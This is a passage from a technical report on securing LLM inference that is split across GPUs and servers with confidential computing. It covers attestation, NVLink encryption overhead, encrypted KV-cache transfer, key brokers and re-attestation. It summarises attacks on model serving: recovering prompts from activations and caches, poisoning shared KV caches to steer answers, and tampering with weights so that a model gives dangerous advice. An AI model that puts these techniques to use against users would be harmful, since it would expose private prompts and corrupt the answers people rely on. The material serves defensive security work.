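A verifier has to show that every device on the links is genuine and that no other device is connected to them. NVIDIA's *Architecture* sets out the order in which its tool for Protected PCIe does this. With a common nonce and a link to the CPU quote added, the procedure for one H100 server in the running example is:

1. The software in the VM counts the devices and stops unless it finds eight GPUs and four switches.
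2. It checks that all twelve are in Protected PCIe mode.
3. It derives a separate nonce for each device from the client's nonce *n*.
4. It collects and checks the eight GPU reports.
5. It collects and checks the four switch reports.
6. It compares the connections between the devices with the expected topology. This data has to come from the devices' signed reports, because the host could falsify any other list.
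7. If everything passes, it sets the GPUs to their ready state and includes all twelve reports in the CPU quote.

For switch number *j*, the nonce can follow the same pattern as for the GPUs:

*n*ⱼ = H("switch" ‖ *n* ‖ H(*pk*) ‖ *j*)

The value *G* in the report data field then covers the GPU reports *R*₁ to *R*₈ and the switch reports *S*₁ to *S*₄:

*G* = H(H(*R*₁) ‖ … ‖ H(*R*₈) ‖ H(*S*₁) ‖ … ‖ H(*S*₄))

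NVIDIA's own tool instead generates one nonce for the GPUs and an unrelated one for the switches, as the sample run in NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows. Both come from inside the VM, so the output alone doesn't prove to a remote client that the evidence is fresh. Deriving all twelve nonces from *n* fixes this.

The tool can also load evidence from a file instead of collecting it from the devices. This is useful for testing, but the file could contain reports from another server. The measured startup script should therefore fix the tool's options so that an operator cannot select a file. The tool's acceptance policy is not configurable, so the operator cannot loosen it, but the model's owner cannot make it require newer firmware either. The owner can apply stricter rules to the original reports if the VM passes them on.

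The steps differ on Blackwell. Nertney's guide assigns switches to the confidential VM only on Hopper, so the VM on a B200 server cannot request attestation evidence from them in the same way. This is tolerable if NVLink encryption ends at the GPUs and includes tags and counters, because a malicious switch could then only drop or delay data. If NVLink lacks either, security again depends on the switch firmware. NVIDIA does support attestation for some switches outside a VM. Its documentation for separate switch systems lists NVSwitch firmware among the components that can provide signed measurements over SPDM.

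Setup mistakes often show up at startup. In *After launched the 8 gpu tdx vm, nvswitch raise error*, another forum thread, a user had put eight GPUs and four switches in Protected PCIe mode, but the VM repeatedly failed to initialize the switches. Someone replied to ask which GPU generation the user had, because Fabric Manager runs in different places on Hopper and Blackwell. A failure like this keeps the service offline but exposes no data.

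### How one unprotected GPU exposes the rest

Suppose seven GPUs pass every check and the eighth has no protection. The host can read more than an eighth of the data, because it can read the eighth GPU's memory and every all-reduce gives that GPU the full sum *s*. An attacker who has the model's weights could use these sums to recompute the KV caches on the other seven. Only the protected GPUs' slices of the weights would stay secret.

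Protecting only seven of the eight GPUs would not make the model's answer any safer. The eighth GPU contributes to every sum, so a host that controls it can alter any step of the computation without tampering with NVLink. A switch with malicious firmware could also alter the computation on Hopper, where partial results pass through the switches in plaintext.

NVIDIA requires all GPUs in a server to use the same mode, and the verifier should enforce this itself. It should report overall success only if every expected device passed. A rule that accepts any valid GPU report, or checks only the devices the operator chose to list, would miss an unprotected GPU.

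### What the draft profile can certify

The token format proposed by Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA follows the same all-or-nothing rule, but its July 2026 draft, by Kostal and colleagues, assumes that each GPU keeps the secrets it receives inside its own protected environment and that GPUs may not share confidential data over NVLink. A model split across eight GPUs doesn't meet this assumption, because the GPUs exchange such data 160 times per pass.

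The conflict depends partly on what counts as a secret. The draft mainly concerns secrets that a relying party releases, such as the key to the model's weights. The VM can use that key on the CPU and send each GPU only its own slice of the weights, so neither the key nor the weights need to cross NVLink. The token could therefore still support the decision to release the key, but it cannot support a promise that prompts stay protected, because partial results derived from them cross NVLink.

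| What a user of the split model needs to know | Whether the draft's token can certify it |
|---|---|
| The CPU, the VM and each GPU passed their checks | Yes |
| These components belong together | Yes, if the binding claim is "true" and the verifier's method is sound |
| The switches are genuine | No, the draft has no section for switches |
| The GPUs have the expected connections | No |
| NVLink protects the partial results | No, the draft assumes there are none |
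| The group has not changed since attestation | No, the draft requires the platform to block changes |

The profile could cover split models if it added claims for the link's protection, the switches and the topology. The existing claim about the purpose of each GPU appraisal might be a good place to identify multi-GPU operation, since it already distinguishes some GPU modes. For now, a service that splits its model should send users the group's original evidence along with the token.

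A service can also avoid the conflict by running a full copy of the model on each GPU, so that no partial results cross NVLink. A B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so it can hold the 140 GB of weights with about 43 GB left over. Answers would arrive more slowly because one GPU would have to read all the weights for every token. There would also be less room for KV caches. An 80 GB H100 could hold a copy only if the operator compressed the weights, which may affect the quality of the answers.

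### What NVLink encryption costs

Asad and Grunseid tested a server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors, eight B200s and driver 595.71.05. They ran each workload with and without protection on the same machine. They switched TDX and GPU confidential mode on together, so the losses include the effects of both.

In the first test, which measured NVLink directly on four GPUs, encryption reduced the bandwidth of copies between GPUs by 11 to 18%. All-reduce speed fell from 185 to 156 GB/s. The reported loss for all-reduce is 10%, but these speeds work out to a loss of about 16%.

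The loss was usually smaller when the GPUs served a model. Most tests used MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion parameters but activates only 6 billion for each token.

| Model and split | Input and output tokens | Simultaneous requests | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 over 8 GPUs | 1,024 in, 2,048 out | 32 | 2.8% and 3.6% in two sets of runs |
| MiniMax-M2.7 over 4 GPUs | 1,024 in, 2,048 out | 32 | 1.5% |
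| MiniMax-M2.7 over 8 GPUs | 1,024 in, 2,048 out | 128 | 5.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 over 8 GPUs | 1,024 in, 256 out | 32 | 14.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 over 8 GPUs | 32,768 in, 2,048 out | 16 | None measurable |
| MiniMax-M2.7, attention split over 2 GPUs | 4,000 to 32,000 in, 256 out | 32 | From 9.0% to 14.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, attention not split | 4,000 to 32,000 in, 256 out | 32 | From 11.1% to 1.9% |

The first two rows are the most reliable because they use medians of five runs. The others are single runs, which can be off by about two percentage points. The last two rows also use different software settings, so they are best compared with each other.

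Asad and Grunseid attribute most of the loss to reading the prompt, when the GPUs exchange partial results for many tokens at once and NVLink bandwidth limits their speed. While writing the answer, the GPUs exchange small amounts of data, and these transfers mostly overlap with reading the weights. This explains why the loss is largest for short answers, but not why it disappeared for 32,768-token prompts, where the input was sixteen times as long as the output. Random variation is too small to account for this, so some other factor must also matter.

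Encryption could also slow inference by delaying small messages. A short write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds with encryption and 3.7 without. If each of the 160 exchanges in the running example had the full extra delay, a token would take 1.7 milliseconds longer and a 500-token answer almost 0.9 seconds longer. MiniMax-M2.7 showed no slowdown with a single request, so its serving software apparently avoids most of this delay, but other setups may not. Tinfoil (2026) found that protection on Blackwell increased the time between tokens by about 1% with well-adapted software, but by more than 100% in some tests with few simultaneous requests.

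None of the serving tests ran a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, across several GPUs. The nearest equivalent is a training test with a dense 41-billion-parameter model on all eight GPUs. Each training step took 13% longer with 16-bit numbers and 24% longer with 8-bit numbers, because faster 8-bit computation made communication a larger share of the time. Training involves more communication than inference, so the running example should lose less performance than this, though perhaps more than the 3% measured for MiniMax-M2.7.

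The operator can reduce the loss by splitting the model across fewer GPUs. On four B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 lost about half as much to encryption as on eight and still delivered 94% of the throughput. Each server in the running example could hold two copies of the 70-billion-parameter model, each split across four GPUs with 35 GB of weights per GPU. Individual answers might take longer, because a dense model gains more from extra GPUs than MiniMax-M2.7 does, but the two copies could serve different users at the same time.

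## Passing activations and caches between servers

NVLink encryption protects data only within a server or, with Vera Rubin, within a rack. The two servers in the running example communicate through network cards, cables and switches that the operator controls. The data they exchange depends on how the operator divides the work.

### Two ways to divide the work

If the operator divides the model by layers, the first server runs layers 1 to 40 and the second runs layers 41 to 80. After layer 40, each token is an activation of 8,192 two-byte numbers, which the first server sends to the second:

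8,192 × 2 bytes = 16 KiB per token.

If the operator divides the work by phase, the first server runs all 80 layers on the prompt (prefill), and the second writes the answer (decode). The second server needs the KV cache to do this. In every layer, the cache holds a key and a value for each token, and each of these has eight heads of 128 two-byte numbers:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 320 KiB per token.

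The same formula gives 256 MiB for a 2,048-token prompt on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. This matches the figure in *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026).

| | Divided by layers | Divided by phase |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on each server | About 70 GB | 140 GB |
| Data sent for an 8,192-token prompt | 128 MiB | 2.5 GiB |
| Data sent during a 500-token answer | About 8 MiB, plus each token's ID on the way back | None |
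| Location of the KV cache | Each server keeps the part for its own layers | Moves from the first server to the second |

Dividing by layers sends far less data but adds a network delay to every token of the answer. The second server selects each token and must send it back before the first can start on the next one. Based on the B200 transfer times that Asad and Grunseid measured, the four PCIe crossings in this loop would take about 0.13 milliseconds per token, or 65 milliseconds for a 500-token answer, excluding network time.

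Dividing by phase has become the industry standard, according to *Not All Prefills Are Equal*. The cache normally travels only from the prefill server to the decode server, so a follow-up question goes through both servers again. Moving the cache slows inference even without encryption. *RAPID-Serve* (2026) tested the serving program vLLM on eight AMD GPUs in one server, four for each phase. On average, moving the cache reduced throughput by a factor of 1.4 and increased the time to the first token by a factor of 1.9.

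*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) calculates the network speed a prefill server needs by dividing the size of the cache by the time it takes to process the prompt. If the server takes half a second to process 8,192 tokens, it produces 5.4 GB/s of cache. The paper proposes sending caches between data centres, which would also expose them to cables outside the operator's buildings.

### What an eavesdropper can recover

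Like the partial results on NVLink, activations can reveal the prompt to an eavesdropper who has the model's weights. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different activations. It also presents SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt one token at a time. Given the earlier tokens, only one candidate for the next token should produce the observed activation. Recovering a 1,000-token prompt from a 128,000-token vocabulary takes at most 128 million trials, which is feasible for an operator with GPUs.

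Other methods do not test every candidate. The methods in *What Does the Server See?* (2026) and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) start from a guess and adjust it numerically until its activations match the observed ones. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) studies systems in which different participants run different layers, and reconstructs prompts from patterns in the intermediate results.

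*Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates three attacks on the KV cache. The first reverses the calculation that produced the cache. It would not work on the running example, where the calculation reduces 8,192 numbers to 1,024 for the key, so many inputs give the same result. The second compares the stolen cache with caches that the attacker computes for candidate tokens, and it works on any layer. In the third, the attacker adds to the cached context an instruction to repeat what came before.

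Secret weights make these attacks harder, but relying on their secrecy is unwise because a leaked model is much harder to replace than a leaked key.

Luo and colleagues propose KV-Cloak, which scrambles caches with secret matrices and usually adds less than 1% to latency. They consider full encryption too slow for caches, but that looks too pessimistic for current CPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured about 13.9 GB/s of AES-GCM on one core, so eight cores could encrypt 2.5 GiB in about 24 milliseconds. KV-Cloak is designed to prevent reconstruction rather than tampering, so a service using it would still need authentication tags.

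### Why the network card is outside the protected area

Fast AI networks use remote direct memory access (RDMA). A network card reads data from memory on one machine, and a second card writes it into memory on another, with little work for either CPU. *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* (2026) describes two versions. In one, the CPU first copies the cache from the GPU to a buffer in ordinary memory. In the other, called GPUDirect RDMA, the network card reads GPU memory directly.

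GPU confidential mode blocks direct transfers between GPU memory and the network card, which NVIDIA lists as incompatible in its August 2025 release notes. The host controls the card, and neither the CPU quote nor the GPU reports cover the card, so if it had access to protected GPU memory, it could send the cache anywhere.

The cache therefore takes the longer route through both CPUs:

1. The first GPU encrypts the cache and places it in a bounce buffer.
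2. The first VM decrypts it into private memory.
3. The first VM encrypts it again with a key that it shares with the second VM, and writes the ciphertext to shared memory.
4. The network cards carry the ciphertext to shared memory on the second server.
5. The second VM copies it to private memory, checks the tag and decrypts it.
6. The second VM encrypts it for its own GPU, again through a bounce buffer.
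7. The second GPU decrypts it into protected memory.

The first GPU's ciphertext can't go straight to the second GPU, because each GPU shares its session keys only with its own VM. Every byte is therefore encrypted three times and decrypted three times. Four of these six operations run on CPUs and take about 0.8 seconds of one core's time for an 8,192-token prompt.

The delay depends on how much of this work runs in parallel. If each of eight B200s transfers its share at 10 GB/s, eight cores per server handle the network encryption, and the network runs at 400 Gbit/s, the stages take about 170 milliseconds in total. With one GPU channel and one core on each side, they take almost a second. Sending each layer's cache as soon as it is ready would hide part of this delay. These are estimates from separate measurements, not results from a test of split serving.

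### Where to encrypt

The network cards or the GPUs could also do the encryption, but each alternative has a problem.

| Place of encryption | Who can read the plaintext | Current support | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential VM | The VMs and GPUs | Works with current hardware | About 0.8 core-seconds for 2.5 GiB, including transfers to and from the GPUs |
| Network card | Also the cards, and the host unless the VM can admit the card | Cards can encrypt, but admitting them requires TDISP | No measurement in confidential mode |
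| GPU | Only the GPUs | Needs custom software, and the data still passes through the bounce buffer | No measurement for this use |

A network card can only encrypt data it can read. Without TDISP, the card can read only shared memory, so the VM would have to put the plaintext there, where the host can read it too. An operator who advertises an encrypted network may therefore protect users from someone tapping the cable but not from the operator. NVIDIA's BlueField-4 card doubles the encryption capacity of its predecessor, according to the blog post *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), but faster encryption does not solve this problem.

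Network cards that process the data need even more trust. *ShadowServe* (2025) proposes using smart network cards to compress caches on one server and decompress them on the other. Encrypted data barely compresses, so these cards would need access to the plaintext, and users would need attestation for them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that switches that compute on data in transit would also have to be trusted devices.

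Encrypting data on the GPU would keep the plaintext away from the CPUs, but *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) explains that AES-GCM only partly suits a GPU. Its encryption step handles every block independently, while its authentication step processes the blocks in sequence. Programmers can split that sequence into parallel pieces, but this requires extra computation.

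Asad and Grunseid expect direct transfers to return once a platform supports TDISP for both the GPU and the network card. Until then, encrypting the data in the VM is the practical choice.

### Admitting a worker

Before the servers exchange data, each must verify that the other is genuine and has the right role. A key broker, a program that releases keys only to machines that pass attestation, can establish this. It preferably runs in its own confidential VM. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for confidential containers include a Key Broker Service among the supported components.

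Let a worker be one confidential VM with its eight GPUs. Admission could work as follows:

1. The model's owner signs a plan that lists the permitted software measurements, the model's hash μ and the available roles. A role ρ might be "prefill, layers 1 to 80".
2. The worker generates a key pair and receives a nonce *n* from the broker.
3. The worker requests a CPU quote with *D* = H(*pk*) ‖ H(*n* ‖ *G* ‖ ρ ‖ μ) in the report data field, where *G* covers the GPU reports as before.
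4. The broker checks the composite evidence and compares the role and the model hash with the plan.
5. The broker encrypts the current group key *K*ₑ with the worker's public key and sends it together with a signed list of members. The number *e* identifies the current membership.
6. Workers *a* and *b* derive a separate key for each direction, for example *K*(*a*→*b*) = HKDF(*K*ₑ, *a* ‖ *b*). HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys.
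7. When a worker joins, leaves or restarts, the broker increases *e* and sends a new random group key to the current members. They finish any messages in progress and delete the old key.

Changing the key whenever a member leaves or joins keeps former members from reading later traffic and new members from reading traffic recorded before they joined. The key should also change when a worker restarts, because a worker that restarts with the same key might reset its message counter to zero and reuse encryption nonces.

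The broker can't learn a worker's role from the launch measurement alone. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem in the company's Kubernetes system. Two programs on the same machine have the same attestation, because the machine measures its software at launch, before anyone knows which programs will run. The broker can't rely on the scheduler for the role either, because the operator controls the scheduler. The system therefore identifies the program itself, and refuses the key to a program that has the right image but the wrong launch arguments. In distributed inference, these arguments typically set the worker's role and layer range.

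COCOON's *GPU Confidential Computing*, which documents a network of confidential inference workers, explains that models are too large to include in the TDX measurements. COCOON instead uses dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks each disk block against a tree of hashes, so a single hash identifies the whole model. Its workers also do not start if their GPU fails attestation. However, the certificate that a worker presents to others does not include the GPU result, so they have to infer from the worker's measured software that its GPU passed.

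Any member of a group that shares a key can derive the key for any pair of members. This makes no difference with two servers, but in a pool of 100, a single compromised worker could read and forge everyone's traffic. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes an alternative for secure clusters, in which the operator declares which devices may communicate and each device generates its own key for its outgoing data. Separate keys are better for a large pool because a compromised worker exposes only its own connections.

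NVIDIA's tools cover only part of this procedure. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires the operator to register the VM image's hash before the key broker releases production keys. Its network rules cover the gateway, the key broker, the software registry and NVIDIA's servers, but not another inference worker. An operator who splits a model across workers has to design and test the connection between them separately.

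### A valid cache attached to the wrong request

Two admitted workers with a shared key can still produce a wrong answer, because encryption protects a message's contents but the receiver cannot determine from encryption alone what they are for.

In *HAWK* (2026), a system that moves caches between different types of chip, the decode server sends a request number to fetch a cache, and the prefill server returns the cache's size and its position in a buffer. A hostile host could exploit this exchange if the request numbers and positions were unencrypted.

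Suppose Ana and Ben each send a 1,000-token prompt, as requests 41 and 42. The first server computes two caches of about 313 MiB each and encrypts both correctly. The host swaps the two buffer positions in the accompanying metadata. The second VM decrypts Ben's cache, finds a valid tag and attaches it to request 41. The model continues from Ben's prompt, and the VM encrypts the answer for Ana. No check fails, and Ana receives a reply to Ben's private question.

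AES-GCM can prevent this because its tag can also cover associated data, which the cipher authenticates but does not encrypt. For message *i*, the sender computes

(*c*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ) = AES-GCM(*K*, *N*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ),

where *a*ᵢ contains the request, stage, layer range, model version and sequence number. The second VM builds *a*ᵢ from what it expects. It expects request 41, but the tag on Ben's cache covers request 42, so the check fails and the VM rejects the cache.

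| Field in the associated data | What could pass without it |
|---|---|
| Request | Another user's cache |
| Stage | A prefill result where the receiver expects a decode result |
| Layer range | Activations from layer 40 that enter layer 51 |
| Model version | A cache from before the owner updated the weights |
| Sequence number | An old activation in place of the current one |

A size check would not catch most of these errors. In the running example, every layer passes on 8,192 numbers per token, so an activation from the wrong layer has the right size. *RAC* (2026), which presents a method for compressing activations, notes that an activation's meaning depends on the model revision, the placement of layers and the points where the operator cuts the model.

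The first VM can compute the request number from the client's public key and the encrypted prompt. The number must not come only from the gateway, because a hostile gateway could give Ana and Ben the same one. In a design like *OpenPcc*, the client encrypts the prompt to the first server, so the second server can't derive the client's session key. The first VM should therefore send the second server the key for the answer in the same authenticated message as the request number, so that the host cannot pair Ana's key with Ben's request.

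Finally, the second VM must be able to check that the cache is complete. *fabric-lib* (2025), a communication library whose cache transfer has been tested in production, sends each layer's cache as soon as it is ready. The decode server starts once the expected number of transfers have arrived. With 80 layers and eight GPUs, one prompt's cache could arrive in 640 pieces. If a hostile host delivered one piece twice and dropped another, the count would still be 640, so the VM should keep a list of the expected pieces and accept each one exactly once. The authentication tags add only 10 KB to a 2.5 GiB cache.

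### Checking every worker or trusting a coordinator

Users also have to decide whose evidence to check. If the client checked every worker itself, as *OpenPcc*'s client does with its single node, it would have to check all 26 pieces of evidence from the two H100 servers.

Large services tend to delegate attestation checks to their own servers. In Google's Private AI Compute, the client attests a frontend server and opens an encrypted connection to it, and the frontend then opens encrypted channels to the services that run the model (The Hacker News, 2025). Google says its trusted nodes attest one another. Nodes in Apple's Private Cloud Compute similarly validate other nodes "on behalf of a user's device", according to a copy of its security guide's table of contents on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents.

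| | Client checks every worker | Client trusts an attested coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence the client checks | All of it | The coordinator's |
| Moving a request to another worker | Client must check and encrypt again | Coordinator can do it |
| Client's own firmware policy | Client can enforce it | Only if the coordinator supports it |
| Effect of a compromised coordinator | Does not apply | It can admit false workers for every user |

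Even after verifying both servers, a client relies on the first VM's software to send the cache only to the second VM. The client must therefore know from the measurements that this software enforces this restriction.

A coordinator needs more scrutiny than an ordinary worker because more depends on it. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's system, including the frontend and the encrypted channels. The review excluded the platform based on AMD SEV-SNP, so it did not test the CPU protections that the platform relies on.

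Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes precautions for its new service on Google Cloud, which uses Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple keeps attested keys in a separate confidential VM that receives no external input, so a bug in the code that reads user requests should not expose the keys. For components that could leak user data if compromised, software attestation depends on at least two independent manufacturers. Apple also keeps an append-only record of the hardware in the fleet. All these protections were still being phased in during the summer preview.

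For two fixed servers, direct checking seems best, because the client can cache the results and the amount of evidence is manageable. For a large, constantly changing pool, a coordinator is more practical. The coordinator should include a hash of the current member list in its own quote and publish the workers' original evidence, so that clients and auditors can check its decisions. Connections between workers must also avoid the relay weaknesses of attested TLS.

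### Caches in shared pools and on disk

A service can save time by keeping caches after a request ends. If many prompts begin with the same long document, the servers can process it once and reuse the cache. *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* describes pools of memory that a whole rack can share. NVIDIA expected its partners to offer AI storage systems based on its STX design in the second half of 2026.

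Luo and colleagues report that large services deliberately move caches out of the protected environment and into memory or storage pools, almost always in plaintext. The operator can then get them without attacking the CPU or GPU. A service that wipes the cache after every request, as *OpenPcc* does, can't also keep it in a pool.

If a service does keep caches, the VM should encrypt each block before it leaves private memory. The block's label can also bind it to its context:

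label = HMAC(*K*ₗ, customer ‖ μ ‖ layer range ‖ all tokens up to the end of the block).

HMAC is a hash that uses a secret key, here *K*ₗ. With an ordinary hash, the storage operator could guess a prompt, compute its label and see whether the pool contains it. The label must be computed from all earlier tokens because each token's attention keys and values depend on them.

The AES-GCM tag should cover this label so that the check fails if the host returns a different block. Replaying an old copy does little harm because the same tokens and model produce essentially the same cache. Deletion is harder because the host may have kept a copy, but the service can give each customer a separate encryption key and destroy it when the data must be deleted.

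The storage keys need a separate replacement schedule from the group keys. Replacing them with every new group key would make the whole pool unreadable after each restart, but never replacing them would let a compromised worker read old blocks long after leaving the group. It makes sense to keep the storage keys during planned restarts, and to replace them and discard the caches after a suspected break-in.

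Sharing caches between customers is unsafe even with encryption. In *HijackKV* (2026), an attacker supplies text whose cached form steers later answers that reuse it. The attack worked on three models and four datasets, even when the serving software recomputed 10% of the reused cache. An authentication tag would not stop this attack, because the trusted server computed the harmful cache itself. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (2026) lists attacks that overwrite the cache or flip bits in shared blocks. Tags detect such changes to stored blocks, but not changes by an attacker who can already write to protected GPU memory.

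Shared caches can also reveal prompts through timing, because a prompt that matches a stored block gets a faster response. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* cites several studies that found such leaks. Luo and colleagues consider exploiting them impractical when blocks contain 16 tokens, because an attacker must guess all 16 at once. This argument is convincing for random text but less so for forms and standard letters, where the attacker may already know most of a block. A confidential service should therefore share caches between customers only for public text, such as its own system prompt, and compute those caches itself.

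## Testing the chain and keeping it valid

Suppose a client checks all 26 pieces of evidence from the two H100 servers at nine o'clock and finds nothing wrong. At ten, a GPU in the second server fails and a technician replaces it. Every signature the client holds is still valid, because each one covers evidence of the machines' state at nine.

### The fixed configuration in the draft profile

The draft token format from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA (Kostal et al.) largely avoids this problem by assuming that the CPU and GPUs stay the same from deployment until the VM ends. A token reflects their state only when the evidence was collected, and any later change requires full re-attestation. Adding a GPU to a running VM breaks the assumption. The draft requires the platform to block such changes but does not name the component that should do it.

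The measured software inside the VM, not the operator, is responsible for that job. It should refuse any GPU that appears after startup and stop serving if a GPU disappears.

The configuration must stay fixed for as long as clients accept the token. The draft's sample token is valid for eight hours, while the tokens *OpenPcc* uses are valid for five minutes. One of the sample's nonces is a date and time that matches the start of the token's validity to the second. A service that used such a nonce could not prove its evidence was fresh, because an operator can predict a clock time and collect evidence for it in advance.

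### Events that make evidence stale

A service cannot recall a token that clients already hold, but the VM can make it useless by deleting the private key that the token certifies. Deleting the key is a good response to most changes. The VM then has to generate a new key pair and attest again, which takes about two seconds.

| Event | What should trigger fresh attestation | What to drop |
|---|---|---|
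| GPU reset | The driver loses its session with the GPU | That GPU's session keys and any NVLink keys of its group |
| GPU replacement | A GPU disappears, or an unknown device certificate appears | The same keys, plus the VM's key pair and the group key |
| Driver or firmware update | The operator releases a new VM image or GPU firmware | All keys of the old VM |
| VM migration | The platform identity in the quote changes | GPU session keys, the VM's key pair and the group key |
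| Certificate revocation | A regular query finds a revoked certificate | Every key the affected machine received |
| New worker | The key broker changes its member list | The old group key |
| New model weights | The model's owner approves a new model hash | The VM's key pair, all KV caches and the old model key |

A GPU reset is safe at first because the GPU loses its session keys and the next transfer fails. The risk comes during recovery, because the host can choose the GPU's mode and the GPU may come back without protection. COCOON's setup script, for example, turns confidential mode on from the host. CENSUS had to return its GPU to the ready state after every VM reboot. A script that automates this step should repeat the full check on all eight GPUs each time, since one unprotected GPU exposes the work of the others.

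A driver update changes the evidence from both chips. A reply in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* explains that the VM image includes some of the GPU's firmware, which the driver loads onto the GPU. The model's owner therefore has to update the reference values for the CPU quote and the GPU reports together, or correct servers will fail attestation.

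Updating the driver inside a running VM would be worse, because the launch measurement and boot registers would keep their old values and the quote would describe a driver that no longer runs. With a read-only image, every update requires a new VM, and the old one can finish its requests before shutting down. The operator in the running example could update one server at a time, running at half capacity while doing so. CENSUS took about 20 minutes to set up a VM, including installing the driver at first boot. A prepared image would avoid that installation.

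Migration moves a running VM, including its private keys, to another host. Its GPU sessions can't move with it, because the other halves of the session keys are in the old GPUs. Existing tokens would also identify the platform the VM has left. It is simpler to forbid migration and admit a new worker on the new host.

Revocation changes nothing on the server, so it triggers no response from the VM, and the verifier has to check for it. The draft's token lists the revocation status of each GPU certificate and the version of the Intel data used to determine the CPU's status, so a client can require a recent version. With the sample's lifetime, however, clients could accept a certificate for almost eight hours after its revocation. If a stolen key led to the revocation, new keys protect only future traffic, because the thief may already have the weights and earlier prompts.

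New model weights need to be checked separately. NVIDIA describes a scheme in which the publisher signs a model and users verify the signature with a public certificate. The signature shows who published the model and that nobody has altered it, but older versions also have valid signatures. To prevent a rollback to one of them, the owner has to approve the hash of a specific version.

The confidential computing company OPAQUE has proposed an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, that ties weights to approved hardware. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, its public demonstration used synthetic evidence rather than reports from real chips. The demonstration therefore doesn't yet show that refusing unapproved hardware works on an actual GPU.

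### When an attacker takes over attested software

Fresh attestation does not detect every change. For example, a malicious prompt could trigger a memory bug in the serving software and give an attacker control of the running program. Because this changes neither the files nor the launch measurements, the VM can still answer a new nonce with a valid quote while the attacker reads prompts and copies the private key.

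Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents a related demonstration on model weights, which the security company carried out with NVIDIA in October 2026. According to 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, the researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Another altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Such an attack takes less than a minute.

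In a report quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), Eclypsium calls the problem an "integrity gap" between the files that passed verification and the state that produces the answers. Geller (2026) explains in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that the easiest target is the host's operating system, kernel and drivers. NVIDIA replied that strong memory access protections block this route.

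In the running example, NVIDIA's reply is right about the host, which cannot reach protected GPU memory in confidential mode. It does not cover the kernel and driver inside the VM, which have full authority over the GPUs. The VM could rehash the weights periodically, which would reveal a change unless the attacker also controlled the hashing program.

### Attesting what the software does

Control-flow attestation tries to detect a takeover by recording the path a program takes through its code. A verifier compares the record with a map of permitted paths. Until recently, such systems covered only CPUs. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *WarpGuard*, extended the method to programs that run partly on a GPU. Most of them work at NVIDIA. The system works as follows:

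1. Before deployment, WarpGuard maps the permitted paths through the CPU program and through each GPU kernel. It also needs a policy for every place in the CPU program that launches a kernel, with the permitted kernel and number of threads.
2. At run time, WarpGuard inserts recording code into both programs.
3. At each launch, it records (*j*, *h*, *s*, *q*), where *j* is a counter, *h* a hash of the kernel, *s* the launch settings and *q* the place in the CPU program that made the call.
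4. While the kernel runs, the GPU records its path. GPU threads run in groups of 32, called warps, which usually take the same path, so one thread records for the whole group.
5. The verifier compares the CPU, launch and GPU records with the maps and policies.

The launch record matters because checking the CPU and GPU programs separately can miss an attack at the boundary between them. If an attacker makes the CPU program launch a genuine but wrong kernel, both programs still follow permitted paths, and only their combination is wrong.

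| Attack | What should reveal it | What the prototype did |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked CPU program | Forbidden path on the CPU | Recorded CPU paths but did not check them |
| Hijacked GPU kernel | Forbidden path on the GPU | Detected a reproduction of a published attack |
| Altered kernel | Unknown kernel hash | Recorded the hash for manual inspection |
| Genuine kernel in the wrong place | Hash that the policy for that launch does not permit | Recorded the hash and launch location for manual inspection |
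| Changed launch settings | Settings that the policy does not permit | Recorded the settings for manual inspection |

Only the second attack was part of a practical test. For the last three, Lindenmeier and colleagues argue from the design.

Their kernel hash also looks weaker than they suggest. They write that it covers all instruction bytes, but their implementation hashes only the position and operation code of each instruction, so changing a constant could leave the hash the same. The hash function, FNV-1a, is built for speed, and an attacker can construct two kernels with the same 64-bit value.

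Lindenmeier and colleagues call WarpGuard's overhead moderate. On eight small vision models, recording every block of GPU code made inference 15.5 to 120 times slower. A lighter mode, which records only the start of each function, made it 1.9 to 6.9 times slower. ResNet-50, an image classifier, handled about 318 queries per second without WarpGuard, 82.1 in the lighter mode and 20.5 in the full mode. With the lighter mode's slowdown, a ten-second chat answer would take 19 to 69 seconds.

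Most of the overhead came from the tools that insert the recording code. CPUs have hardware that can trace a program with less than 5% overhead, but NVIDIA's GPUs have no publicly available equivalent.

Lindenmeier and colleagues also tested WarpGuard on hardware very different from the running example's, a Jetson Orin Nano, which is a small board for robots with 8 GB of memory and no GPU confidential mode. They trust the operating system, the GPU driver and CUDA. The GPU keeps its records in memory that a hijacked GPU kernel could overwrite before the CPU collects them. WarpGuard cannot handle kernels that software compiles at runtime, as PyTorch sometimes does. A language model's launch settings can also change with the batch size, so a policy would need to permit ranges rather than single values.

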